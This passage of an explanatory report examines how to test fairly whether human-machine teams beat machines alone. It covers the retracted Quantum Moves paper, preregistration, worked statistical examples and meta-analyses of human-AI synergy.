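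The physicist Dries Sels tried a much simpler search. In Sels (2017), *Can math beat gamers in Quantum Moves?*, a typical run divides the atom's journey into 40 time steps and allows 128 tweezer positions at each. The algorithm starts with random positions. It goes through the 40 steps in random order, trying all 128 positions at each step while holding the others fixed, and keeps the best. It repeats this sweep until no change helps. One sweep requires 40 × 128 = 5,120 fidelity calculations and takes a few seconds on a laptop. Many runs stopped improving within about four sweeps.

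Sels also worked out a path for the tweezer from physical theory, without a numerical search, and it beat almost all the players. He thought people did fairly well because the best strategy is the intuitive one of moving the water without spilling it.

Allan Grønlund, a computer scientist at Aarhus University, where the game was made, checked these results in *Algorithms Clearly Beat Gamers at Quantum Moves* (2019). He found that Sels's search beat every player, as did gradient ascent, a standard method that repeatedly adjusts a solution in the direction that raises its score. Physicists had used gradient ascent on such problems since 2005, but the *Nature* paper didn't discuss it. Grønlund's own version of the method behind KASS also beat the players, which suggested that something was wrong with KASS itself.

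He asked the researchers for their code and received it almost half a year later. Grønlund (2020), in *Explaining the poor performance of the KASS algorithm implementation*, traced the failure to one wrong sign. KASS was supposed to change the tweezer's power in the direction that increased fidelity. In simplified form, the correct update is

new power = old power + step size × (rate at which fidelity rises with power)

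KASS had a minus sign where it needed a plus, so each update changed the power in the wrong direction. The program gradually switched off the tweezer that was supposed to carry the atom. When Grønlund held good positions fixed and let the program change only the power, fidelity fell with the original sign and rose with the corrected one. A plot of the tweezer's power would have revealed the error.

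The comparison had another flaw. The paper stated that the KASS algorithm had refined both the players' solutions and the computer-generated guesses, but Grønlund showed that a different algorithm had refined the players' solutions. The machine-only system therefore lacked both the human starting points and the working optimiser that the hybrid had. The researchers acknowledged both findings.

*Nature* retracted the paper on 22 July 2020 at the researchers' request, according to an editor's note on Science News' *Gamers outperform computer at quantum task*. Neither account of the corrected result supports the claimed human advantage. Grønlund found that KASS with the right sign beat all the player solutions, while the researchers wrote in ScienceAtHome's *A mistake in numerical codes causes retraction of our Nature paper* that the numerical method performed roughly on par with their human-computer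 results.

The group then ran a new comparison, with new code, on three problems, including the original one. In *Crowdsourcing human common sense for quantum control* (2020), Jensen, Gajdacz and colleagues tested gradient ascent from both random and players' starting points, and Sels's search from random starting points.

| Problem | Gradient ascent, random starts | Sels's search, random starts | Gradient ascent, players' starts |
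|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying an atom | Missed the best strategy | Found the best strategy | Found the best strategy |
| Splitting a cloud of atoms | Found the best strategy | Did much worse | Found the best strategy |
| Shaking a cloud into a higher energy state | Best at some durations | Found nothing useful | Best at other durations |

Players' starting points were the only ones that gave roughly the best results on all three problems, so people may have helped. But the size of their advantage depends on which machine-only systems they are compared with. On the original problem, players look essential if the comparison includes only gradient ascent, but adding Sels's search makes them look unnecessary. A stronger baseline would run both algorithms and keep the solution with the higher fidelity, which a computer can calculate without human help. This baseline would match the players' starting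 points on the first two problems, and on the third each would do better at some durations.

Jensen and colleagues also suggest that gradient ascent would probably have found the best strategy for carrying an atom if its random starting points had been generated in a better way. On that problem, 536 players supplied about 32 starting points each, or roughly 17,000 in total. The researchers got this work for free, but a comparison that gave both sides equal resources would count the players' hours.

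### Repeating the test

The Quantum Moves claim was wrong when it was made, because standard methods that beat the players already existed. Even a sound result in favour of a hybrid holds only against the machine-only systems available at the time. The 2005 freestyle tournament, for example, doesn't show whether two amateurs would improve on a current engine. Testers should therefore date their results, name the version of every program, and make the test easy enough to repeat when a better machine-only system appears.

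Researchers can repeat a comparison with newer machines if they keep the cases, the reference answers, the scoring program and a record of what each system cost. Running a new machine on the old cases then needs no new human work, provided that the machine hasn't seen the answers during training. If the new machine beats the old hybrid, the claim that the hybrid outperforms machines alone no longer holds.

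People might do even better with the new machine. If they have the final say, testers must bring them back to find out, because their decisions depend on the advice they see. When people have answered independently of the machine, testers can instead combine the stored answers with the new machine's by the same fixed rule and find out in minutes whether the human answers still improve the score.

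Several unfair comparisons leave signs that a reader can look for in a published result:

| Unfair comparison | Sign that reveals it |
|---|---|
| The machine-only system is weak or broken | A simple standard method beats it, or a plot of its output makes no sense |
| The hybrid has a better program as well as a person | The advantage disappears when both systems use the same program |
| People have information that the machine lacks | Their reasons mention facts missing from the machine's input |
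| The hybrid has more time or money | The report gives computing costs but leaves out people's hours |
| The best of many people faces one machine run | The report names a winner but doesn't count the attempts |
| Any second opinion would have helped | Nobody tried a second machine in the person's place |
| The score can't separate the systems | Almost every system gets the same result |

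## Deciding in advance what would refute the claim

The claim that human-machine teams do better than machines alone is hard to refute. If a team loses, supporters of the claim can say that the task was unsuitable or that the people needed more training. Supporters and critics therefore need to agree before the test on a narrower claim and on the results that would count against it.

### A claim that can fail

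Suppose the law firm in the brake-part case is considering paying lawyers to check the 100,000 emails that its program ranked closest to the cut-off, where the program makes most of its mistakes. The firm first works out how much the checking must improve accuracy to justify its cost. A lawyer who costs $150 an hour and spends 72 seconds on each email costs $3 an email. If a wrongly sorted email costs the firm $100 on average, the lawyers must correct at least three more emails per hundred than they change from right to wrong, a gain of 3 percentage points in accuracy.

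The firm can now write down the whole claim:

| Part of the claim | What the firm writes |
|---|---|
| Task | Sort emails as relevant or irrelevant under the written definition |
| Population | The 100,000 emails closest to the cut-off, and the firm's own lawyers |
| Systems | Hybrid: a lawyer sees the program's answer and has the final say. Baselines: the program alone and a lawyer alone |
| Measure | Percentage sorted correctly, according to outside lawyers who don't know which system gave which answer |
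| Smallest worthwhile gain | 3 points over the better baseline |
| Result in favour | The whole 95% confidence interval lies above 3 points |
| Result against | The whole interval lies below 3 points |
| Undecided | The interval includes 3 points |

A 95% confidence interval is a range that testers calculate around an estimate. If they repeated the test many times, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true gain.

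*Preregistration* means filing such a plan, with a date, in a public registry before collecting any data. The plan also fixes the number of cases and the method of analysis. Without a plan, testers have many chances to find a result they like. By convention, a result is *statistically significant* if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. But a tester who tries five unrelated measures has a 23% chance of at least one significant result even if the hybrid adds nothing (1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23). Testers may still run other analyses if they label them as unplanned and check any surprising result on new cases.

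### A worked test on 200 emails

The firm draws 200 of the 100,000 emails at random. A lawyer working alone sorts 140 correctly, the program alone sorts 156, and the hybrid sorts 162. The program is the better baseline, so the firm compares its answers with the hybrid's, email by email:

| | Program right | Program wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid right | 140 | 22 | 162 |
| Hybrid wrong | 16 | 22 | 38 |
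| Total | 156 | 44 | 200 |

Both systems were right on 140 emails and both were wrong on 22, so all the evidence about which is better comes from the other 38.

- **Gain.** The hybrid alone was right on 22 emails and the program alone on 16, so the gain is (22 − 16)/200 = 0.03, or 3 points.
- **Variance.** Score each email +1 if only the hybrid was right, −1 if only the program was right, and 0 otherwise. The average score is 0.03. The variance, which measures how much the scores vary, is the average squared score minus the square of the average: 38/200 − 0.03² = 0.1891.
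- **Standard error.** This is the typical amount by which chance moves the estimate: √(0.1891/200) = 0.031, or 3.1 points.
- **Interval.** The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, which is about 6 points. It runs from −3 to +9 points.

The result is undecided under the firm's rule. The lawyer's checking might make sorting slightly worse or improve it by three times the required amount. The evidence for augmentation is much better. The hybrid beat the lawyer working alone by 11 points, and even a cautious calculation that ignores the overlap between the hybrid's and the lawyer's answers gives an interval of about 3 to 19 points.

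Having both systems sort the same emails helped, because an easy email then raises both scores and leaves the difference unchanged. If each system had sorted a separate random sample of 200 emails, the interval for the hybrid's gain over the program would have been about −5 to +11.

The firm could have worked out beforehand that 200 emails were too few. Testers usually want 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the gain is real. For that, the true gain must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors above zero. The 1.96 is the threshold for significance, and the 0.84 leaves room for bad luck, since chance pushes an estimate down by more than 0.84 standard errors only 20% of the time. To detect a gain of 0.03, the standard error can be no larger than 0.03/2.8 = 0.0107. The number of emails is the variance divided by the square of this figure:

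n = 0.1891 / 0.0107² ≈ 1,650

This assumes that the two systems would still disagree on 19% of emails, a rate the firm could estimate from a small pilot. With only 200 emails, the firm had about a one-in-six chance of detecting a true 3-point gain.

Even with 1,650 emails, the firm might not learn whether the checking is worth its cost. If it again measured a gain of 3 points, the interval would run from about 1 to 5, which would show that the lawyer helps, but not that she helps enough to cover her pay.

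### Why a non-significant result doesn't show equality

The hybrid's gain over the program was not statistically significant, because the interval includes zero. But the interval also includes a gain of 9 points, which would be worth three times what the lawyer costs, so the result doesn't show that the two are equally good or justify dropping her. A test with very few cases will almost never find a significant difference, even if the two differ.

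To justify dropping the lawyer, the firm needs a *non-inferiority test*. It chooses a margin, which is the largest loss it would accept, and tries to rule out a loss that large. Here the margin is 3 points, since a smaller loss costs less than the lawyer does. The test starts from the assumption that the program alone is at least 3 points worse than the hybrid, and calculates

z = (program's score − hybrid's score + margin) / standard error

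The firm rejects the assumption if z is above 1.96. Here z = (78 − 81 + 3)/3.1 = 0, so the program fails the test. The firm has shown neither that the hybrid is better nor that the program alone is good enough.

Passing this test is the same as getting the "result against" in the firm's plan, because both require the interval for the hybrid's gain to lie entirely below 3 points. If the two systems were really equal and disagreed on 19% of emails, the firm would again need about 1,650 emails for an 80% chance of passing. A 5-point margin would cut that to about 600, so the firm has to set the margin before it sees the results.

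### Hedges' g and the ratio of means

Percentage points suit a single task, but researchers who compare experiments also have to deal with scores in dollars, minutes or marks out of ten. *Hedges' g* puts these on a common scale by dividing the gain by the spread of the scores:

g = J × (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / pooled standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from their average, and "pooled" means the two groups' values are combined. J corrects a slight overestimate in small samples and is about 1 − 3/(4N − 9), where N is the total number of people.

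Suppose 20 people with a program average 81% and 20 people without one average 75%, with a standard deviation of 10 points in each group. Then J = 1 − 3/151 = 0.98, and g = 0.98 × 6/10 = 0.59. If the participants were trained professionals whose scores had a standard deviation of only 5 points, the same 6-point gain would give g = 1.18. The value of g therefore depends partly on whom the researchers recruited, and a firm can't use it to judge whether a gain is worth paying for. Vaccaro and colleagues used g to pool experiments on many different tasks.

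Campero and colleagues (2022), in *A Test for Evaluating Performance in Human-Computer Systems*, proposed a simpler measure, the *ratio of means*. It divides the hybrid's average score by the better of the two baselines:

ratio = hybrid's mean / max {person's mean, machine's mean}

A ratio above 1 means synergy. The law firm's ratio is 81/78 = 1.04, a 4% improvement. In 79 published results, the highest ratio was 1.36, and over half of the studies found that the combination did worse than the better of its two parts. *A Test for Evaluating Performance in Human-AI Systems*, a later version of the work, also includes a survey of people who run such experiments. Their median guess for the average ratio was 1.2, but the actual average was 0.96. Researchers with expectations that high have good reason to commit to a plan before they see their data.

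The ratio is meaningful only on a scale with a true zero. An object at 100 degrees Fahrenheit, for example, is not twice as hot as one at 50. Ratios of percentages can also understate improvements near 100%. A rise from 98% to 99% halves the errors but gives a ratio of only 1.01. The researchers therefore also calculated the ratio from odds, which divide the success rate by the failure rate. In the law firm example, the odds are 81/19 = 4.26 for the hybrid and 78/22 = 3.55 for the program, a ratio of 1.20. The hybrid's three-point lead is thus a 4% improvement when measured by success rates and a 20% improvement when measured by odds.

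The plan should also name the method of analysis, because two reasonable methods can give different results. In one experiment, 100 programmers built copies of web pages with and without GPT-3, an early large language model. The simple ratio of average speeds was 1.17, but a statistical model that adjusted for page order and difficulty gave 1.27. GPT-3 couldn't do this task alone, so the only baseline was the programmer working without it.

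Average scores can also hide the benefit of having a person involved. A journal referee reviewing Campero and colleagues' work objected that people supervise machines in high-stakes settings mainly to catch rare, serious errors, according to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. An error rate of even 0.1% can cripple a software system, but preventing those errors would hardly change an average score. If this is the expected benefit, the claim should be stated in terms of serious errors, and the test will need many more cases. If testers see no serious errors in n cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so they would need about 3,000 cases without one to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

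### People and cases are both samples

The firm's interval accounts only for chance variation in which emails it sampled. Only one lawyer worked with the program, and another might have gained 8 points or lost 2. To make a claim about its lawyers in general, the firm would need to sample lawyers as well as emails.

Suppose ten lawyers each sort the same 200 emails with the program's help. That yields 2,000 answers, and treating them as independent gives a standard error of 1 point. But they aren't independent. The program gives the same answer to an email every time, so an email that it gets wrong offers all ten lawyers a chance to gain. A skilled lawyer will likewise gain on many emails. If the lawyers' true gains have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the average gains on individual emails have one of 30 points, the calculation is

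standard error² = 4²/10 + 30²/200 + 975/2,000 = 1.6 + 4.5 + 0.5 = 6.6

where 975 is the variance left over once lawyers and emails have been accounted for. The standard error is √6.6 = 2.6 points, more than two and a half times the naive figure. Hiring a thousand lawyers wouldn't bring it below 2.1 points, because the 200 emails would still be the same.

The GPT-3 experiment used 100 programmers but only two web pages, one with 27 components and one with 13. The analysis treated the programmers as a sample from a larger population, but two pages are too few to show how much the gain varies from page to page. The result is therefore better evidence about other programmers copying those two pages than about building web pages in general.

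### The cost of picking the better baseline

Testers can only estimate how well the person and the machine each perform alone. If they use the higher of the two test scores as the baseline, that score tends to be inflated by luck, which makes it harder for the hybrid to beat.

Suppose the person and the machine are equally good, and chance moves each measured score independently with a standard error of 3 points. The higher of two scores equals their average plus half the gap between them. The average is right in the long run, so the bias is half the typical gap:

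- The gap has a standard error of √(3² + 3²) = 4.24 points.
- The average size of such a gap, ignoring its sign, is 0.80 times its standard error, or 3.4 points.
- Half of that is 1.7 points.

A hybrid exactly as good as both baselines would therefore score, on average, 1.7 points below the higher-scoring one, and a true gain of 3 points would look like 1.3. The bias is greatest when the baselines are equally good. In the law firm's test, where the program beat the lawyer by 8 points, it is less than a tenth of a point. The bias also grows with the number of candidates. Keeping the highest score from five equally good programs raises the baseline by about 3.5 points. Reporting only the best of five hybrids exaggerates the hybrid's gain instead.

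Testers can avoid both errors by choosing the best baseline and the best hybrid on one set of cases, then comparing them on another. Or they can compare the hybrid with the person and the machine separately, and claim synergy only if the hybrid significantly beats each.

### An inventory game with 69 players

In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered test that found synergy. Participants in a classroom experiment managed the stock of a single product, deciding each period how much to order without knowing future demand or exactly when their orders would arrive. They earned a profit on each sale and paid to store unsold stock. Their score was their total profit as a share of what they would have earned by meeting all demand with nothing left over.

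A standard formula from operations research recommended an order in each period. In some arrangements, a language model received the formula's recommendation and could override it. Demand for the three products came from real sales at the clothing company H&M. Each of the 69 participants was supposed to play one game with each product, under a different randomly assigned arrangement each time. Some ran out of time, so the data cover 187 games instead of 207. The researchers also ran the formula once on each product and the language model 100 times, with nobody intervening.

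| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person who sees the formula's advice | 0.466 |
| Language model that sees the formula's advice | 0.482 |
| Person who sees both the formula's and the language model's advice | 0.534 |
| Language model that decides, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |

People did best when they saw all the advice and had the final say. Baek and colleagues compared this hybrid with the better baseline for each product. On average, the hybrid scored 0.534 and the baseline 0.484, a gain of about 10%. To test whether chance could explain the gain, they used a *bootstrap*: they drew 10,000 random samples from the participants, allowing repeats, and recalculated the gain for each. The one-sided p-value, the probability of a gain at least this large if the true gain were zero, was 0.0001.

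Part of the gain seems to come from people noticing lost orders. In one game, some orders never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as stock in transit and so recommended ordering too little. The language model sometimes failed to detect the losses, while many participants noticed them and ordered more.

The p-value reflects uncertainty about people but not about products. The bootstrap resampled the participants but kept the same three histories of demand and deliveries, so it supports the claim that other students would gain on these three products. A retailer with thousands of products would want to know how the gain varies between them, and the results suggest it varies a lot. The researchers also estimated a stricter gain, which required each person to beat both the machine and their own unaided score. It averaged 0.048 for the first product, −0.012 for the second and 0.022 for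 the third, and only the first was clearly different from zero. Treating these three numbers as a sample of products gives a rough interval for the average gain across products, from about −0.06 to +0.09.

No participant was in both groups for the same product, so Baek and colleagues couldn't observe this stricter gain for any individual, but they could estimate the minimum share of people who benefited. Suppose 70% of the baseline scores were below 0.5, but only 30% of the hybrid scores were. Then at least 40% of people must have moved from below 0.5 to above it. Using the largest such gap, they estimated that at least 30% to 60% of participants benefited, depending on the product. These minimums may be too high, because the largest gap between two samples can't be negative, so chance tends to inflate it. With about 21 people in each group, the gap can average up to 17 points even when the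 groups don't really differ.

The choice of baselines also leaves room for doubt. The "person alone" could see the formula's advice, so the experiment never measured unaided people. The classroom comparison also left out a different combination, in which the language model forecast demand and the formula calculated the order. That combination did better in the researchers' larger machine-only benchmark when delivery times were predictable.

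### A machine-only result from a trial without one

The inventory researchers could run the machine alone because a mistake only lost points in a game, but a court can't let a formula set bail as an experiment. In the Dane County trial, a judge made every decision and saw a formula's recommendation in a random half of the cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the results to work out how the formula would have done by itself.

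The researchers first compared the judge's decisions with and without the recommendation, which they could do because the two halves were alike. Suppose each half has 1,000 defendants, and the same number in each would behave well if released. If the judge releases 12 more of these people in one half, then 12 fewer of them must have faced unnecessary bail there. The researchers can count the released people who behaved well and those who didn't, so they can calculate the difference in total errors between the halves without knowing the total for either half.

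The formula's own errors are harder to work out, but only the cases in which it disagreed with the judge matter. Among the 943 cases decided without a recommendation, there were two kinds of disagreement:

- In 195 cases the judge released someone for whom the formula recommended bail. The records show how these people behaved.
- In 89 cases the judge demanded bail from someone the formula would have released. Nobody knows how they would have behaved.

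Suppose 40 of the 195 missed a court date. The formula was right about those 40 and wrong about the other 155, so it made 115 more errors than the judge on this group. On the 89 unknown cases, it could have made anywhere from 89 fewer errors than the judge to 89 more. Overall, it therefore made between 26 and 204 more errors in 943 cases, or 3 to 22 points more. The range is wide, but the formula does worse at both ends of it. (The 40 is invented, and the counts of disagreements are real.)

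The other half of the trial narrows the range. Suppose each half has 1,000 people, and the formula would release 640 of them. Without the recommendation, the judge releases 545 of those 640, and 90 miss court. The outcomes for the other 95 are unknown, so between 90 and 185 of the 640 would miss court if released. With the recommendation, the judge releases 570 of the 640, and 85 miss court. That leaves 70 outcomes unknown and gives a range of 85 to 155. Since the halves are alike, the true figure should lie in both ranges, between 90 and 155. This reduces the number of people in doubt from 95 to 65, and the range for the difference in error rates from 19 points to 13.

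The method works for any program that can process the case files, including one created after the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues also used it to test a large language model. Like the formula, the model classified defendants less accurately than the judge did. Seeing the formula's recommendation made the judge agree with it about 5.6 percentage points more often but did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Dyevre (2026) reviews research on such tools in *Man and Machine* and similarly concludes that they have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

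The trial's findings are provisional, because Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests and present the results as an illustration of their method. They assume that the recommendation affects defendants only through the judge's decision, which would be false if a judge told a defendant about a high risk score and this changed the defendant's behaviour. They also count bail as correct for anyone who would offend if released without it, even though some of those people would offend after posting bail too, so the judge's decision made no difference for them.

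## What the pooled experiments show

Each experiment described so far tested a few tasks with one group of people, so its result might not hold for other tasks or machines. A *meta-analysis* averages the results of many experiments and looks for what the better results have in common. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-machine teams usually beat people alone, but on average do worse than the better of the person or the machine working alone. Researchers have since reanalysed its data and done a similar analysis for language models, and the main result has held up.

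### The 2024 averages

Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases for work published between January 2020 and June 2023 and found 5,126 papers. They included a paper if it described an original experiment with numerical scores for humans alone, machines alone and the two together. The paper also had to give the number of participants and the spread of their scores, or enough information to calculate them. The 74 papers that qualified contained 106 experiments. These yielded 370 effect sizes because many experiments tested several versions of the human-machine team or scored it in several ways.

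| Comparison | Average effect (Hedges' g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid against the better of the two (synergy) | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Hybrid against the person alone (augmentation) | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Hybrid against the machine alone | 0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |

The hybrids beat people alone, and perhaps machines alone, but did worse than the better of the two. This can happen because the better one changes from task to task. Suppose a person scores 60% and a machine 80% at reading scans, while the person scores 80% and the machine 50% at summarising reports. A hybrid that scores 75% and 78% averages 76.5%, above the person's 70% and the machine's 65%, but it scores below the better one on each task. The synergy figure therefore applies to an organisation that knows which of the two to use for each task. An organisation that doesn't know may gain from a hybrid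 even without synergy.

The bias from picking the better baseline can't explain all of the −0.23. Even if the two baselines were equally good and each was estimated from 50 scores, the bias would be only about 0.08.

The synergy estimate doesn't depend on any single experiment. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out one effect size, experiment or paper at a time, the average stayed between −0.28 and −0.19. They found no sign that journals had favoured particular results on synergy. But small experiments tended to report larger gains from augmentation, which often happens when those with disappointing results go unpublished. The true average gain over people alone may therefore be below 0.64.

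### Decisions and creation

In decision tasks, where people chose from a set of options or gave a number, synergy averaged −0.27 (interval −0.44 to −0.10). In creation tasks, where they produced something open-ended such as a text, it averaged 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48). The difference between the two types of task was statistically significant, but the gain in creation tasks was not, and only 34 of the 370 effect sizes came from such tasks. The press release, GlobeNewswire's *Humans and AI* (2024), made the stronger claim that in many creative tasks, such as summarising social media posts, the combination was often better than the best of people or machines alone.

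Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides naturally, with people supplying the idea and machines filling in the routine parts. Hybrids may also have done well at creation tasks because the machines of the time wrote poorly, and that advantage could disappear as machines improve. In creation tasks, the hybrid beat the machine alone by 1.07 but the person alone by only 0.52, which suggests that people were usually better than the machines. In decision tasks, it beat the machine by 0.22 and the person by 0.65, so the machines were usually better there.

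### When the machine is better alone

Which of the two was better alone made a larger difference than the type of task:

| Better alone | Effect sizes | Synergy (interval) | Hybrid against person alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 121 | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) | 0.40 |
| Machine | 249 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) | 0.74 |

In the first row, synergy and the gain over the person measure the same thing. Their values differ slightly because they come from separate statistical models.

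Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that this split arises because more accurate people are better at judging when to trust the machine. But a stronger machine is also harder to beat, which could produce much of the split even if people were always equally good at judging when to trust it.

Suppose a lawyer working alone sorts 700 of 1,000 emails correctly. She then works with a weak program that is right 60% of the time, and later with a strong one that is right 90% of the time. Her errors are independent of the programs' errors. When she and either program disagree, she chooses the right answer 70% of the time.

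| | Weak program | Strong program |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 420 | 630 |
| Only the lawyer right | 280 | 70 |
| Only the program right | 180 | 270 |
| Disagreements she settles correctly | 322 of 460 | 238 of 340 |
| Hybrid's total | 742 | 868 |
| Gain over the lawyer alone | +42 | +168 |
| Gain over the better of the two | +42 | −32 |

The lawyer settles 70% of disagreements correctly with either program, yet she shows synergy with the weak program and a loss with the strong one. If she always accepted the strong program's answer, she would be right in 270 of the 340 disagreements, or 79%, so she does worse by using her own judgment. With the weak program, she would be right in only 61% of disagreements if she always kept her own answer, so her 70% is an improvement.

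In the pooled results, people gained more from machines that were better than they were (0.74) than from machines that were worse (0.40). With the better machines, the hybrid still fell short of the machine alone because the machine's lead over the person was larger than the person's gain. The split between the two cases is therefore weak evidence that less skilled people are worse at judging the machine.

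The harder baseline doesn't explain everything, because a skilled person is hard to beat too. If the lawyer were right 90% of the time and the program 70%, and she still settled only 70% of disagreements correctly, she would end up 32 emails below her unaided score. But in the pooled experiments, people who were better than the machine scored higher with its help than alone. Part of the reason may be that people tend to keep their own answers, which causes far fewer errors when they are usually right than when they are usually wrong. To improve on their unaided scores, they must also have recognised some of the cases in which the machine was right.

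The experiment with hotel reviews and bird images gives some support to the authors' hypothesis. Assuming that people and the machine erred independently, participants settled about 60% of their disagreements with the machine correctly on the reviews, compared with 69% if they had always followed the machine. On the birds, they settled about 86% correctly, compared with 61% if they had always kept their own answer. The two baselines were similar, so most of the difference between the tasks came from how well people chose. Testing the hypothesis across many experiments would require each person's unaided answer to each case, but the meta-analysis has only average scores.

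### How far the averages apply

Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that 97.7% of the variation in synergy reflects real differences between experiments and between the hybrids within them, rather than chance. Their figures imply a standard deviation of about 1.1 for the true effects. If these follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between about −2.4 and +1.9, so a firm that knows only the average can't predict whether its hybrid will succeed. Among the decision tasks scored by accuracy, 140 of 315 effect sizes were positive.

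In more than 95% of the systems, the person saw the machine's output and had the final say. The averages are therefore mostly evidence about people who check a machine's advice. Only three experiments gave people and machines separate subtasks in advance:

- Physical therapists corrected the features that a program used to assess patients, and the program then made the assessment. It was right 93% of the time, against 87% without their corrections and 75% for the therapists alone.
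- A program classified some images and passed the others to a person, which is a form of referral. Together they scored 84%, the program alone 75% and people alone 67%.
- A program drafted summaries and people edited them. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, above the program's 4.7 but below the 5.8 that people achieved by writing their own.

The average synergy in these experiments was 0.22, but with four effect sizes the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87.

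Average synergy rose from −0.56 in papers published in 2020 to 0.11 in those from the first half of 2023. Over the same period, the hybrids' advantage over people alone rose only from 0.64 to 0.81, while their performance relative to machines alone rose from −0.21 to 0.67. The improvement seems to come mainly from later researchers choosing tasks or machines that gave people a larger lead over machines, rather than from people and machines learning to work together.

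The inclusion rules also excluded any task that a person alone or a machine alone can't do, because one of the baselines would have no score. Human-machine teams might be most useful on those tasks.

### Outcome feedback

In the 2024 data, synergy differed little between experiments where the machine explained its answers (an average of −0.25) and those where it didn't (−0.21), although many researchers have hoped that explanations would help people use a machine better. Berger, Burton and colleagues argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026) that people also need a chance to learn whether the machine is right. They reanalyzed the same 74 papers and recorded what participants could learn during each experiment.

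In the typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in a single session with no practice. They also got no *outcome feedback*, meaning they weren't told the right answer after each case. Without it, a participant can't learn, for example, that the machine is reliable on clear photographs but not on blurred ones. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave outcome feedback, and they supplied 98 of the 370 effect sizes.

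| Condition | Effect sizes | Synergy | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

A 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right. The loss without feedback is fairly clear, but the gain with feedback could be zero. The estimated difference between having feedback and not having it is 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. When the machine gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

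These results are correlational because none of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. Berger and colleagues had to compare studies that also differed in their tasks, machines and participants. Only four of the ten studies they list combined feedback with explanations. Participants in those four predicted reoffending; judged product reviews and answered law-school admission questions; labelled images; or identified leaves and livers. If people happened to be good at these tasks compared with the machines, synergy would have been higher even if the feedback had no effect. Berger and colleagues adjusted for the other features that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, one at a time, and the direction of the result stayed the same in all 12 models. But four studies are too few to separate the effects of several features at once.

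Three of the datasets recorded individual cases, so Berger and colleagues could check whether people's behavior changed over time. Participants learned to agree more with a machine that was better than they were, provided they had useful information about its performance. This is more direct evidence of learning, but it isn't evidence of synergy. Someone who learns to follow the better machine every time will only match its score. To achieve synergy, people have to learn which of the machine's answers to reject.

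A direct test would randomly assign people to four groups, with or without explanations and with or without feedback, and compare the groups on new cases where nobody gets feedback. The machine-only system should receive the same right answers that people get as feedback and be allowed to adjust to them, because it might also learn from them.

Even if feedback works, many organisations can't provide it during the job because outcomes are missing or slow to arrive, as in bail and lending. The law firm could instead ask outside lawyers to decide the right answers for a few hundred emails, then let its own lawyers practise on those emails, with the answers provided, before they start.

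### Experiments with language models

The search for the 2024 meta-analysis ended only seven months after the release of ChatGPT. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the work for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). They built AI agents that find papers, screen them for eligibility and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 peer-reviewed papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set.

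| | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Synergy | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

Generative AI has not changed the overall result. The lower synergy figure doesn't show that hybrids have become worse, because the two intervals overlap heavily and the 2026 average rises to −0.20 when eight outlying experiments are excluded.

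The two rows for 2026 rest on very different amounts of evidence. Papers qualified even if they never tested the machine alone, and most hadn't. Only 54 of the 451 experiments, with 171 effect sizes, could be used to measure synergy. Researchers who test the machine alone may also choose different tasks, perhaps ones that a machine can plausibly finish by itself.

In the newer experiments, people and machines scored about the same on creation tasks, while machines were clearly better at decisions. If people had a lead in creation tasks before 2023, they seem to have lost it. Synergy was higher when people and machines handled different subtasks, which fits tentative evidence from the three earlier experiments. But Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, so they treat this as a hypothesis for future experiments. They also found larger gains over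 people alone when the machine gave explanations, but this doesn't show that explanations help people beat the machine.

The 2026 figures depend on AI agents having read the papers correctly. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a second agent, built on another company's model, checked separate samples. It agreed with 90% of the decisions based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers, and it found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. These checks were small, and two models can make the same mistake. The same three researchers also designed both meta-analyses, so no outside team has yet confirmed the result. Because peer review is slow, many of the experiments probably used language models that are now well behind the best.

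Reviews of medical research report similar results from less data. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, a post on the health-information forum HIFA, summarises an analysis of 52 clinical studies of medical AI in general. Clinicians improved with the machine's help, junior ones more than senior ones, but the teams rarely did better than both the clinician alone and the machine alone. Clinicians gained more when they saw the case and the machine's output together than when they judged the case before seeing the output.

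*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten peer-reviewed studies that met its criteria. In the two that measured diagnostic accuracy, clinicians with a model were right 1.59 times as often as clinicians without one, but the interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, too wide to show whether the model helped or hurt. Two studies that scored diagnosis and treatment together found an average gain of about 5 percentage points, but the predicted effect in a new setting ranged from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. In studies that also tested the model alone, adding a clinician did not always improve on its performance.

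## Finding documents

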